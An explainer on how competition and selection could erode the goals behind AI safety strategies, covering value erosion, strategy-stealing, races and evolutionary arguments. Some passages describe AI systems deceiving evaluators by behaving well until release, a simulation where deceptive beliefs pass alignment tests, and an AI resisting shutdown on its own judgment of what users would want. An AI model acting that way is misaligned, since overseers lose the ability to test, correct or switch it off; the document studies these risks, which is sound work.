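# Which AI safety strategies depend on goals staying stable under competition

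## What does it mean for goals to stay stable under competition?

AI safety strategies aim to keep very capable AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Most of them assume that somebody's goals will stay fixed while AI grows more powerful. These may be the goals of the AI systems, of the companies and governments that run them, or of a group of countries that has signed an agreement. Competition can make this assumption unsafe because a company or government that keeps its goals may lose ground to a rival that does not.

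The worry is older than today's AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described futures in which technology keeps advancing while competition among digital minds gradually eliminates everything people care about. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, called the general process value erosion: intense competition gives decision makers a reason to sacrifice any human value that trades off against competitive performance. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, and not every contest leads to one, because people deliberately set up markets and elections and can use them to get what they want.

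Goal erosion is the loss of goals, or of their influence, because acting on them is a competitive disadvantage.

### Goals, drift and selection

A goal, or value, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A means is something the agent wants only because it helps achieve a goal. A charity that runs night shelters has the goal of getting people off the street, and it wants donations as a means. If it has to outgrow rival charities to survive, it will seek donations whatever its goal is, so an outsider may find it hard to tell whether the charity still cares about anything else.

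Alignment means that an AI system has the goals its developers or users intend it to have. An estate agent on commission is misaligned with a seller who wants a high price if the agent mostly wants a quick sale, and nobody may notice the difference until a low offer comes in early. Alignment does not guarantee that the intended goals are good or that they will last. If a company's goals get worse, an AI system that faithfully serves the company will serve the worse goals too.

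Goal stability means that an agent, its copies and its successors keep the same goals through learning, modification and rivalry. A successor is an AI system that another system helps to design or train, or that replaces it. The shelter charity has a stable goal if, thirty years on, with new staff and six branches, it is still trying to get people off the street. Its goal is stable even if it now pays people's rent instead of running shelters, because that changes only the means.

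Value drift is change in goals that nobody chose, whatever its cause. Suppose a charity's founders retire, the newcomers enjoy the annual gala more than the shelters, and after some years the gala has become the organisation's purpose. This can happen without any competition. Engineers who test AI agents use a narrower notion. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as an agent's gradual departure from the objective it started with, and separates drift through action from drift through inaction. An investment agent with a "green" mandate drifts through action when it buys polluting stocks for profit, and through inaction when it fails to sell the ones it already holds. But the mandate is an instruction, which the agent may have followed only as a means to another goal, so departing from it does not prove that any deeper goal has changed.

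Selection is a change in how common or powerful different goals are, caused by their holders growing or surviving at different rates. Suppose two kinds of charity each run half the shelter beds in a country. One kind spends heavily on fundraising and grows by 5% a year, while the other spends its money on the shelters and grows by 2%. After fifty years, the slower kind has nearly 2.7 times as many beds as it started with, but its share of all beds has fallen from 50% to about 19%, even though no charity has closed or changed its goals.

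The traits that selection favours depend on who or what does the selecting. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that natural selection made animals selfish because they had to compete for resources, whereas AI systems survive by being useful, which makes them submissive and even sycophantic. The argument fits a market in which people decide which systems to keep, but it is less reassuring if AI systems earn money and pay for their own copies. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) adds that harsh competition produced human beings and their values, so competition cannot always be bad for the things people care about.

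Value convergence means that different agents come to hold similar goals. Two neighbours who quarrel over a speed bump may discover that they both want the street to be safe for children and disagree only about whether the bump would help. Assadi thinks much political disagreement could be like this, in which case better evidence would reduce it. Agents can also converge by agreeing on a common programme through bargaining, or through selection, when only one kind of agent is left.

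### Who holds the goals

The most obvious holders of goals are AI systems and their copies and successors. In some respects they should keep goals better than people do. Assadi notes that software need not age or die, that error correction can preserve complicated information indefinitely, and that operators could reset a system that had drifted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a regime that stores a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. But a snapshot protects goals only while its owner can keep using it. If a rival builds a more capable system, the owner has to choose between an old model with known goals and a new one whose goals are less certain.

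Firms and states also have goals, found in their charters and laws and in the wishes of owners, staff and voters. An aligned AI system is only as dependable as the people it answers to, and those people face competition of their own. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population in which some humans direct rewards towards aligned AI at some disadvantage to themselves. When everyone shares the benefit equally, these humans increase more slowly than the others, and selection removes them. Aligned AI loses its advantage as they disappear.

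A coalition bound by an agreement holds its goal differently, because the goal exists only as terms that the members keep, and the members may want quite different things. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could divide the disputed resources 60/40 instead of fighting. But the first country would be stronger once it held its share, and nothing would stop it from making new demands, so the deal could collapse even if neither country's goals changed.

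Most real plans involve more than one of these goal holders. A treaty on AI might bind states, which regulate companies, which train AI systems. The plan could fail if any one of them changed its goals, even if the others kept theirs.

### Three ways competition acts

Assadi says that competition can change which actors dominate, change what actors prefer, or create large externalities, which are harms to people other than the actor. Competition can affect goals in similar ways. It can replace the actors who hold a goal, convert them to a different one, or suppress the goal by putting those who act on it at too great a disadvantage.

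Replacement happens through selection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how countries that take shortcuts on safety, or that lack ethical restrictions on profitable technologies, could pull ahead of more careful ones, so that power passes to the least conscientious. The losers may run out of resources and die out, but Bostrom notes that they may also survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while controlling an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He considers this second outcome a disaster too, because the winners take resources that others would have put to better use.

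In conversion, a single holder's goals change. The same paper distinguishes between careless actors winning and conscientious actors becoming less conscientious to keep up. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described the pressure behind both: once one group adopts an advantageous practice, the others must adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. Adopting a rival's practice can lead to adopting its goals, because an organisation tends to hire and promote people who are comfortable with what it does. Similarly, a developer that keeps training an AI system on whatever wins may change the system's goals.

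When competition suppresses a goal, the holder survives and still has that goal. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes an anonymous participant who expects market pressure to push firms into releasing models even when they understand internally that serious harm is probable. This is one person's forecast, based on an analogy with the car and chemical industries, but it describes how suppression works. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy reports a formal model with a similar result. In the model, firms see enormous value in being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and unsafe development carries some chance of catastrophe. As more firms enter the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and this can happen even if every firm still fears catastrophe.

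Dafoe (2022) roughly estimates how far suppression could go between two great powers. In a standard model of a war of attrition, two rational players keep accepting greater losses or risk until one gives up, and each loses on average a third of the prize's value to it. Suppose a leader thinks winning the AI race would be as large an improvement on the present as the present is on nuclear war. That leader should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war, despite wanting very much to avoid one. Dafoe warns that real races could be worse, because leaders may be overconfident or misread each other.

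Replacement changes which goals are present, or powerful, in the population, and conversion changes the goals of a particular holder. Suppression changes neither, but it can still lead to the same outcome, because events depend on what agents do, and a goal has no effect if competition keeps every agent from acting on it. Bostrom mentions agents that stay competitive only by keeping their better inclinations "perpetually suppressed". He also points out that agents who foresee defeat may cut back on what they value before any rival has overtaken them.

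The difference matters if the competition ends. Suppressed goals still exist, so a truce may be enough for them to guide action again. After replacement or conversion, a truce comes too late, because the people or systems then making the choices will follow their new goals. Assadi makes this point about any future attempt to stop competition and decide deliberately what comes next.

The spread of farming probably involved all three. According to Assadi, farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when growing populations brought them into conflict with hunter-gatherers, who gradually had to migrate, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Some foragers were replaced, and of those who took up farming, some may have come to value the settled life, while others presumably still preferred foraging and farmed because they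 had to. Archaeologists can hardly tell these last two groups apart, and it is similarly hard to tell whether an AI company that shortens its safety testing has come to care less about safety or is only responding to competition.

### Five strategies

Most AI safety proposals for getting through the arrival of very capable AI fall into five broad strategies.

- AI-assisted alignment means using present AI systems to do the research needed to align the next, more capable ones. Its supporters hope that a chain of trustworthy systems can keep up with a pace of development that human researchers could not match alone.
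- Defensive acceleration, also called d/acc, means deliberately speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines and secure software. It aims at a defensive advantage, a condition in which holding what one has costs less than taking it.
- A single dominant power would be one government, alliance or AI system strong enough to prevent threats to its own position, an arrangement that Bostrom calls a singleton. One proposed route is a pivotal act, a single decisive action meant to stop anyone from building dangerous AI.
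- Coexistence accepts a multipolar world, in which several or many actors or AI systems hold comparable power. Its supporters rely on trade, law and mutual checks to stop any of them from taking over and to leave room for human goals.
- Negotiated restraint means that states or companies agree to slow, limit or pause AI development and check that the others comply. Where trust is too thin for a treaty, rivals may instead deter each other by threatening to retaliate against whoever races ahead.

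### The test

Three questions help show how much each strategy depends on goal stability. The first is whose goals must hold, and for how long. A two-year pause requires its signatories to stay committed for two years. A plan that hands lasting authority to an AI system requires that system and all its successors to keep their goals indefinitely, or at least until lock-in. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes lock-in as the point where a distribution of power or values becomes effectively permanent. Counting generations of systems is often more informative than counting years. Bostrom observes that a population of digital minds able to copy themselves might double in days, so the "long run" over which selection operates could be quite short.

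Plans also differ in whether they remove the competition or rely on goals withstanding it. Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted, and strong coordination among many parties could do the same without a central authority. With a strong defensive advantage, rivals would still exist, but a group could ignore them without losing what it has. Removing only some of the competition may not be enough. Bostrom argues that a local power that restrains competition within its borders still competes with other powers, so selection continues between them.

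Assadi turns the three conditions into a rough calculation. Let g be the probability of a world government, c the probability of strong coordination if there is no world government, and d the probability of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability is at least (1 − g)(1 − c)(1 − d), setting aside human extinction and an AI takeover. If g, c and d are each 50%, that minimum is 12.5%. If they are each 80%, it falls below 1%, but the actual probability could be much higher because a world government might exist and still fail to control the competition beneath it.

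Anyone proposing a plan that lets competition continue has to explain why good goals would survive it. The usual explanation is the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good goals can copy any strategy other agents use to gain influence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that this is always true. He thinks that even if researchers solve alignment, agents with good values may compete poorly against agents with "locust-like" values, who pursue growth and power for their own sake.

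The last question is whether the plan needs different parties' values to converge. A treaty can work between parties that want different things, provided each gains from it and can check on the others. A world government that people join willingly may need more agreement. Shared goals make cooperation easier, and Assadi notes that a group whose members all want the same thing has no collective action problem in the strict sense. How the parties came to agree also matters. If they converged because selection removed everyone who valued anything besides growth, they might cooperate well toward a future that none of today's parties would want.

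## Why might competition change goals, and why might it not?

Competition can erode a goal only if holding that goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. A love of leisure seems to do this, since an agent that loves leisure should gather fewer resources than one that loves hard work. But the agent that loves leisure could work hard for a time, gather as much as its rival, and take its leisure later. Much of the debate about goal erosion concerns whether very capable AI systems could do the same, and how much they would lose by doing so.

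### The cost of imitating the winners

If imitation carried no disadvantage, powerful agents might still compete, but competition would no longer influence their goals. This could happen in two ways. A single AI system might improve itself so quickly that no rival could catch up, and keep its original goal throughout. Or many AI systems might design successors that shared their goals perfectly, in which case the initial mix of goals would determine how the future went.

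The case against decoupling is that the leisure-loving agent must preserve its goal while it waits. Its resources pass to later versions of itself, its copies and its successors, which will spend them on leisure only if they still want leisure. So the agent has to check each new design for unwanted changes in goals and reject designs it cannot check, even if they are much more capable. An agent that only wants its successors to be powerful, whatever else they want, can skip the checks and use the best design available. It will therefore grow faster, even if both agents are equally intelligent and patient.

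People face a similar tradeoff even when they aren't designing successors. Some give money to charity while they are young because they fear losing the desire to give. Some deeply religious people avoid learning things that might disturb their faith. These precautions protect a goal, but they can also keep a person from gaining wealth or knowledge. States have had similar trouble with colonies. Many colonies broke away, but some of those became very influential and spread much of the parent country's language and law.

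Competition can also favour stable goals, because an agent whose successors closely resemble it will, other things being equal, have more descendants like itself. Selection should therefore favour an intermediate degree of goal stability, which will vary with circumstances. A reckless agent can gain a lot by moving first when there is unclaimed territory or a new kind of computer design to exploit, but less when every resource already has an owner. New designs are also the hardest to check. This reasoning is speculative, but it suggests that goals would be least secure when AI is advancing fastest.

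The size of the effect depends heavily on whether an agent must devote resources to checking once or repeatedly. Suppose two lineages of AI systems (families that share weights, training methods or ancestry) start with equal resources. If checking leaves the careful lineage 2% smaller in every generation than it would otherwise have been, then after 100 generations it holds only about 12% of the total. If it instead uses 20% of its resources once, on a method of checking that works for all later designs, its share falls to about 44% and stays there. The argument against decoupling doesn't estimate how much checking would take, so it shows only that competition could keep changing goals.

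### Three arguments for decoupling

Philosophers and AI researchers have several reasons for thinking that AI systems could keep their goals. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If so, for every successful agent with bad goals there could be an equally intelligent agent with good ones. This removes one reason for pessimism, the idea that intelligence itself destroys good goals. But the thesis doesn't show that an agent with good goals is likely to exist, or that its goals would be easy to preserve. Even among equally intelligent agents, some may find it much harder than others to design successors they are happy with.

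Goals might also stay stable because of how an AI system is built. If a system stored its goal separately from its knowledge and planning methods, it could upgrade those and copy the goal across unchanged. Current AI systems are not built this way. Even if they were, a goal's meaning could change while its wording stayed the same. A system told to increase its owners' wealth might understand "owner" or "wealth" quite differently after an upgrade. These objections apply more strongly to today's systems than to later ones. Assadi points out that the dominant AI systems of the future might redesign themselves to be more transparent and easier to modify, because this would help them cooperate.

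Coherence theorems provide a third argument. These mathematical results imply, roughly, that an agent will predictably waste resources unless it acts as if maximising a single measure of value, called a utility function. Competition should remove wasteful agents, and an agent with a fixed utility function has good reason to make sure its successors share it. However, a utility function can also count how many powerful successors the agent has, whatever their goals. An agent with that utility function is consistent, as the theorems require, and wastes nothing, but it has no reason to check what its successors want.

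The replies to all three arguments seem sound, but they support a fairly modest conclusion. They also do not imply that competition would lead every world to the same outcome. A future agent would compete mostly against other agents, and there may be many stable arrangements among them. Animals still carry traits that are hundreds of millions of years old, despite constant harsh competition. People's choices about early AI systems might similarly leave lasting traces even if no particular goal stayed fixed.

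### The strategy-stealing assumption

The strategy-stealing assumption is a more exact version of the hopeful side of this debate. Its name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in some symmetrical two-player games has no sure way to win. If the second player had one, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use it.

A theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* extends this kind of reasoning to many players. Each player chooses an action and gets a nonnegative share of a total of 1, which can stand for control over the universe's resources. The shares depend on everyone's actions and possibly on a fact that no player knows in advance. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares too. Taylor proves that, for any whole number k greater than 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can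 get an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k if it knows the other side's policy.

Suppose 99 humans compete with one unaligned AI. The humans learn the AI's policy, which may include some random choices, and each independently follows it. The 100 players are now interchangeable, so each has an expected share of 1/100, and the humans together have an expected share of 99/100. They do not need to be better organised than the AI, because each can act alone.

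The theorem's guarantee rises in steps, so a coalition with 65% of the players is sure of only half the total, and in some games a coalition just short of two thirds cannot get more than half. Minorities have no useful guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which every player names a number and those who name the most popular number share everything. A majority can secretly agree on a random number, which outsiders have almost no chance of guessing. If people with good goals are the minority, they might get almost nothing.

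Taylor also doubts that copying is always possible in practice. The right action for an agent often depends on where it is and what it already has. For example, a mining company cannot copy a rival's plan to dig in a valley that only the rival owns. It would have to work out the rival's general method and apply that method to its own land, and Taylor says it is not obvious how to do this.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applied the theorem to a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. He hoped to show that at least 99% of the universe's resources would go to things humans like. This follows if, for any strategy the AI could use, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, which matters because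 people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

Christiano imagines aligned AI systems using the same methods of reasoning as their rivals to find plans that work equally well, rather than spying on them and repeating each move. The idea is most convincing for money. An aligned AI could make the same investments as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. The idea is less convincing for plans that depend on allies. An agent can gain by working mainly with others who share its values. A rival can copy this strategy if its own values are at least as common, but a rival in the minority may be unable to.

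### How strategy-stealing could fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Many arise because some goals are easier to pursue than others. The most important, in his view, is a failure of alignment. If every very intelligent AI that people can build would fill the universe with paperclips, building one is a good plan only for someone who wants paperclips. Even without AI, large organisations may work better when they pursue simple short-term measures than when they pursue what their members care about. A simple ideology may persuade people more easily than a subtle one. Unaligned AI systems with precise goals might agree on a compromise and form one efficient coalition, while humans who had not yet decided what they wanted failed to form 99 coalitions to match it.

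Other failures arise because agents in the real world are not competing over a fixed total. Suppose 1% of agents care about one thing and 99% about another. The small group could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and the large group cannot copy this threat if it wants the world to survive. Reckless agents might also use profitable technologies that risk extinction. Christiano thinks recklessness is probably not a big problem, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. He has no firm view on how big a problem threats would be.

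People also want things besides influence over the distant future. They want to stay alive, which gives an AI that does not need them a reason to threaten them with an engineered plague. They want to talk to one another, which exposes them to manipulation. And they want to spend some of their resources rather than save them. If humans hold 99% of resources but devote only a tenth of that to the future, while an unaligned AI devotes all of its 1%, the AI accounts for about 9% of the resources that go towards the future. Christiano considers this a one-time loss and adds that the majority could recover some of it by taxing savers.

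Christiano is much less worried about ordinary changes in values between generations, although he calls this the most obvious way that strategy-stealing has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had little hope of getting them, but one who thought later generations would be wiser and should have what they wanted only needed civilisation to avoid disaster. Christiano leans towards the second attitude, because today's values also emerged as earlier generations gave way to later ones. He is more worried about stranger changes, such as those that might follow from genetically engineering humans.

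Overall, he thinks the assumption is not strictly true but is close enough to use as a starting point. He also thinks a large majority would not have to rely on the assumption, since they could stop a minority from doing harm. This is reasonable, but it changes the plan to one that restricts competition. Its success would be little evidence of whether good goals could survive unrestricted competition.

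Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, raised a different objection in an exchange with Christiano. Christiano wanted AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them and keep people in control. Dai argued that this conflicts with success in competition, because people make mistakes, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that pursues a long-term goal as well as it can. For example, users may fail to understand a complicated strategy, and an AI that does only what they can understand may be unable to use the strategies it is supposed to steal.

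Christiano answered that users could ask for money and for continued control over the company and its profits, and leave the method to the AI instead of giving detailed orders such as "start a car company". By "what users want", he meant what they would want after careful thought, not only what they say. Dai replied that this made the idea ambiguous. Narrow instructions seem safe but uncompetitive, whereas broad ones seem competitive but require the AI to judge what its users would want after reflection. An AI that judged wrongly might resist a real attempt to switch it off because it believed its users would not want this if they thought harder.

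Christiano accepted that the AI would still have to be trying to do the right thing, and said the main way his approach could go wrong was that it might not be. He also suggested that developers might insist on corrigibility even where people would not prefer it on reflection. The exchange did not resolve Dai's central worry that the more freedom people give an AI so that it can compete, the more they depend on its goals not changing.

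### Races and power-maximising rivals

Carlsmith, who doubts the strategy-stealing assumption even if alignment is solved, distinguished in 2025 between the work an agent does, the values that direct the work, and what those values are about. When parents hire a security guard, the guard does the work, but the parents' care for their children directs it. Carlsmith expects AI eventually to do almost every job better and more cheaply than biological humans. Human values could still direct that work, so humans could lose the contest for jobs without losing the contest over the future. He worries, however, that the values themselves might be a handicap in competition.

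He separates two problems that writers often confuse. The first is a wasteful race, in which every party would prefer a different result from the one they get. Two countries that fear each other may both build huge arsenals, although both would rather have small ones and spend the money elsewhere. Civilisations racing to settle the galaxy might burn most of its resources on speed, although all of them would rather go slowly. A binding agreement can fix this kind of problem because everyone gains from it, though it may be very hard to reach.

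An agent with power-maximising values, Carlsmith's "locust-like" kind, has less reason than other agents to agree to limits on competition. Suppose such an agent reaches a new galaxy and can burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. An agent that wanted to fill the galaxy with paperclips would be destroying its raw material, so it would gladly agree with its rivals that nobody should do this. The power-maximiser has no reason to agree, because it has no use for the galaxy except as fuel for more growth. It also values building weapons, so an offer of mutual disarmament would not appeal to it.

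Carlsmith suggests several other disadvantages that good values may carry:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when their rivals will do so.
- The most effective way to gain power may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which a good agent counts as a cost even if it wins.
- Good agents may have to protect fragile human beings, whom an enemy can threaten.
- Agents that do not mind value drift save the expense of preventing it.
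- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people of.
- Agents that act quickly and do not reflect may get ahead, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards.

This list is not evidence that good values will lose. Honesty can win allies, and caution can keep an agent alive. Some bad agents also have scruples or weaknesses. Carlsmith concedes that he can choose the rival's values freely, which makes it easy to find some possible rival with an advantage. An agent that wins in one environment may also lose in another. So even if a dangerous set of values is possible in theory, real competition may not produce an agent that holds it.

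He still thinks the danger is real, because competition may push agents towards power-maximising values by small steps. An agent that wants money only as a means must sometimes check whether making more still serves its goal, while an agent that has come to value money for itself never does. If the second kind earns more, it becomes more common, even if nobody set out to build a power-maximiser.

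A world of power-maximisers might have some value. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and it is possible that any mind able to model itself is conscious. They might cooperate when it benefited them, and the programmer and researcher Beren Millidge argues that competition can produce cooperative values. Carlsmith doubts that power-maximisers would be kind to anyone weak. He concludes that the best futures probably require people to prevent them from arising or becoming too strong. But he also worries that a power able to do this everywhere could become a tyranny or halt learning and experimentation.

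### Value erosion and demand for safety

Carlsmith's examples come mostly from the distant future, but Dafoe's idea of value erosion applies to competition among people and companies today. In 2020 Dafoe suggested that global economic competition might already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. Two years later Dafoe added the case of Facebook, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, prepared to tell the US Congress that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese companies. Whether or not this was true, leaders can use a foreign rival in this way as a reason to give up something the public values at home.

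One objection is that competition often rewards safety. Buyers will pay more for a safe car or cot, so manufacturers advertise safety. It is also doubtful that competition explains the loss of privacy, because governments took much of it without facing strong competition, and people gave up much of the rest in return for cheap or convenient services. On this view, the real problem is externalities. If a dangerous AI could harm only its developer and customers, they would have good reason to demand a safe one.

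Dafoe agreed that companies will supply the safety that helps them win customers. He was concerned about the remaining precautions, which protect the developer or the world but do not improve the company's chances of winning. He described competitive pressure as a slope, meaning how much a competitor's chance of winning rises with a little more effort. The slope is flat when the result is pure luck, or when one competitor is so far ahead that extra effort makes no difference. It can be steep when rivals are close.

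Competition can change how much a company spends on safety without changing how much it cares about safety. Suppose a company is competing for a prize worth $500 billion. If moving $1 billion from safety research to faster development raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, the move is worth $5 billion to it. If the company is far ahead and the same move raises its chance by only a hundredth of a point, the move is worth $50 million, and the company will probably leave the money where it is.

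Dafoe also thinks races are wasteful even when nobody outside them suffers. Whatever raises one competitor's chance of winning lowers the others', and each competitor ignores this effect when deciding how much to spend. The University of Chicago model of the race to AGI, in which additional firms make the race riskier, broadly supports this view. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita, one of the model's authors, explains that the project began with the question of how many firms there should be and grew into a study of how governments could change the firms' incentives.

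The objection still narrows the claim. Competition mainly threatens the things people value that buyers cannot see, do not care about, or cannot secure by paying more. When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 extra, only about 2% of its buyers took them, so the company had little commercial reason to fit them in every car. Customers may well pay for an AI system that does not leak their data. They have much less reason to pay for a small reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe, because they would pay the whole extra price and get only a tiny part of the benefit.

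Another objection is that technology and competition have advanced together for centuries while people have become richer and freer. Dafoe replies that earlier revolutions were less beneficial, since life did not obviously improve after the invention of farming. The industrial revolution may have been an exception because it made human labour more productive. States needed educated workers and loyal citizens to be rich and powerful, so competition gave them a reason to treat people well. If AI replaces human labour and governments no longer need popular support, that reason could disappear. This explanation of why the last two centuries went well is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis. Laws and democratic institutions might also protect people even after their labour had lost its value.

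### What could stop competitive pressure?

Assadi gives three conditions for escaping competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination without one, and a strong defensive advantage. Each could come about, but none is guaranteed.

A world government might grow out of existing institutions, or one country might conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar jump could give a country that already had 15% an overwhelming lead. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth can support life. A world government might also become a tyranny, with no outside rival to show its subjects that life could be better.

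Coordination has a better record on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing without any outside authority. They limited licences, divided the water into numbered spots, and drew lots for starting places. Each boat moved one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones, and the fishers themselves watched for cheating. Rivals who develop advanced technology may find cheating much harder to detect. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for a nuclear disarmament inspection that looked honest but accepted false evidence. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a real warhead. Assadi thinks AI might improve negotiation and verification, but warns it might improve deception just as much.

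Assadi's example of a strong defensive advantage is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life for thousands of years while farming spread across the continents, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe may similarly isolate groups of galaxies from one another. A strong defensive advantage also helps strategy-stealing, because an agent that puts off its real goal until it has won enough resources must at some point be safe enough to start using them for that goal. If defence never becomes easy and no agreement or government ends the contest, the agent may have to go on competing forever without ever pursuing its real goal.

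The spread of farming is Assadi's main evidence that competition can shape history against people's wishes. Jared Diamond, a popular historian, called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because Stone Age people had no way to choose together whether humanity should farm. The case is good evidence that competition can spread a harmful practice, but it is weaker evidence about goals, because nobody knows what early farmers valued.

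The spread of farming also supports the three conditions unequally. The Andaman Islands are an example of a defensive advantage working, although it was an accident of geography and weakened once people had better ships. Neither a world government nor worldwide coordination existed in the Stone Age, so the spread of farming is not evidence that either would have stopped it. The case for those two rests on the general argument that a body that can ban a practice can remove its competitive advantage, if it can enforce the ban and wants to.

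Many modern practices survive even though they appear to be competitive handicaps, which seems to count against the argument. Countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. Old constitutions and religions still shape societies for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. Assadi suspects that this freedom from competitive pressure is temporary. Most people now live far above subsistence and can tolerate some inefficiency, but population growth could eventually use up the surplus. Technology also changes conditions too quickly for the fittest institutions to win out, but selection would have more time to work if progress slowed.

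Assadi claims only that these are reasons to take the danger seriously. He is also unsure that anyone can do much about it. The more history follows competitive pressure rather than deliberate choice, the less reason there is to expect that a deliberate attempt to change its course would succeed.

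## How quickly could selection wear down alignment?

Suppose aligned AI systems outnumber self-directed ones by 99 to 1. The self-directed systems spend everything they earn on copying themselves, so their number grows by a factor of 1 + s relative to the aligned systems in each generation. After t generations, the ratio of self-directed to aligned systems is (1 + s)^t / 99. The two kinds become equally common after ln 99 / ln(1 + s) generations, which is about 232 if s is 2% and about 48 if s is 10%.

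Making self-directed systems much rarer at the start delays parity relatively little. If one system in a million were self-directed instead of one in a hundred, parity at a 2% advantage would take about 698 generations, which is only three times as long for a starting share ten thousand times smaller.

The length of a generation matters more. If a generation is the time between one major model and the next, perhaps three months to a year, 232 generations would take 58 to 232 years. If agents could earn enough in a day to pay for new copies of themselves, 232 generations would take less than eight months.

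This arithmetic assumes the advantage stays constant, copies behave like the originals, and nobody removes the self-directed systems. Any of these assumptions could be false, and most disagreements about selection and AI are about whether they hold.

### Does natural selection apply to AI?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would shape AI and tend to make it selfish. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some kinds leave more offspring than others. AI seems to meet all three, because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that do badly.

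Selfishness here means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. For example, a company will struggle to replace an AI system that half its departments rely on. Even if nobody designed that system to be hard to remove, it will probably last longer than one that does a single isolated job, which the company can easily replace.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this would make it selfish. Dog breeding meets them too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders favored those traits and stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think AI is similarly domesticated, because people decide which systems to train, copy and release. Domestication does not make AI safe, since an army could select systems for lethality,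 just as some breeders have selected dogs for fighting.

AI also changes in ways that weaken the comparison with wild animals. Natural selection works best on small changes passed down separate lines of descent, but AI developers borrow freely from rivals and sometimes redesign a system from scratch.

Competition between developers might still produce systems that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became safer over the decades despite commercial rivalry. Airlines that neglected safety lost customers and money, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures that helped to bankrupt Pan Am. This is less reassuring for AI, because much of the harm could fall on people who never bought it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can fail in more ways than a reactor can and that engineers understand it less well, but they see no reason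 why either difference should favour selfishness in particular.

A bigger difficulty is that breeders can select only for what they can see. An intelligent system with bad goals might behave well until its release. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer to the claim that selection would create selfishness from nothing, but a weaker one to the worry that selection could spread bad traits that some systems already have.

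*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates a population of models that each hold a set of beliefs. Each belief has a score on an alignment test and a real value to the world, and models with higher scores leave more descendants. A belief is deceptive if it scores well but does harm. When scores carry no information about real value, a quarter of all possible beliefs are deceptive, and selection raises their share to about 35%. Selection leaves no deceptive beliefs when scores match real value perfectly. Stronger selection for high scores makes the population settle sooner but hardly changes the final share of deceptive beliefs.

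In another version, 10% of the available beliefs came from a group designed to be deceptive, and about 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. Comparing these figures somewhat exaggerates the increase, because the 32% also includes harmful, high-scoring beliefs from other groups. Deception fell substantially only when Eicher combined evaluators that improved, tests that changed over time, and new variation among the models. The simulation shows that domestication depends on the quality of the tests, but it cannot show how common deceptive traits are in real AI systems, because its beliefs are only pairs of numbers.

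A newer objection, from 2026, is that high training costs limit the variety that selection needs. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. They mostly refine methods that already work, and weaker developers often imitate them or train on their models' outputs. The first AI system much more intelligent than people will therefore probably descend from one of today's leading models, and developers will have explored only a small share of the possible designs. Even if ruthless designs would outcompete all others, developers may never build them.

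This is a strong reason to doubt that selection will soon produce entirely alien goals. But variation can also arise without training new models, because thousands of agents can run on the same model with different instructions, memories and tools, all of which are easy to change. If such agents could earn money and copy themselves, selection could act on those differences.

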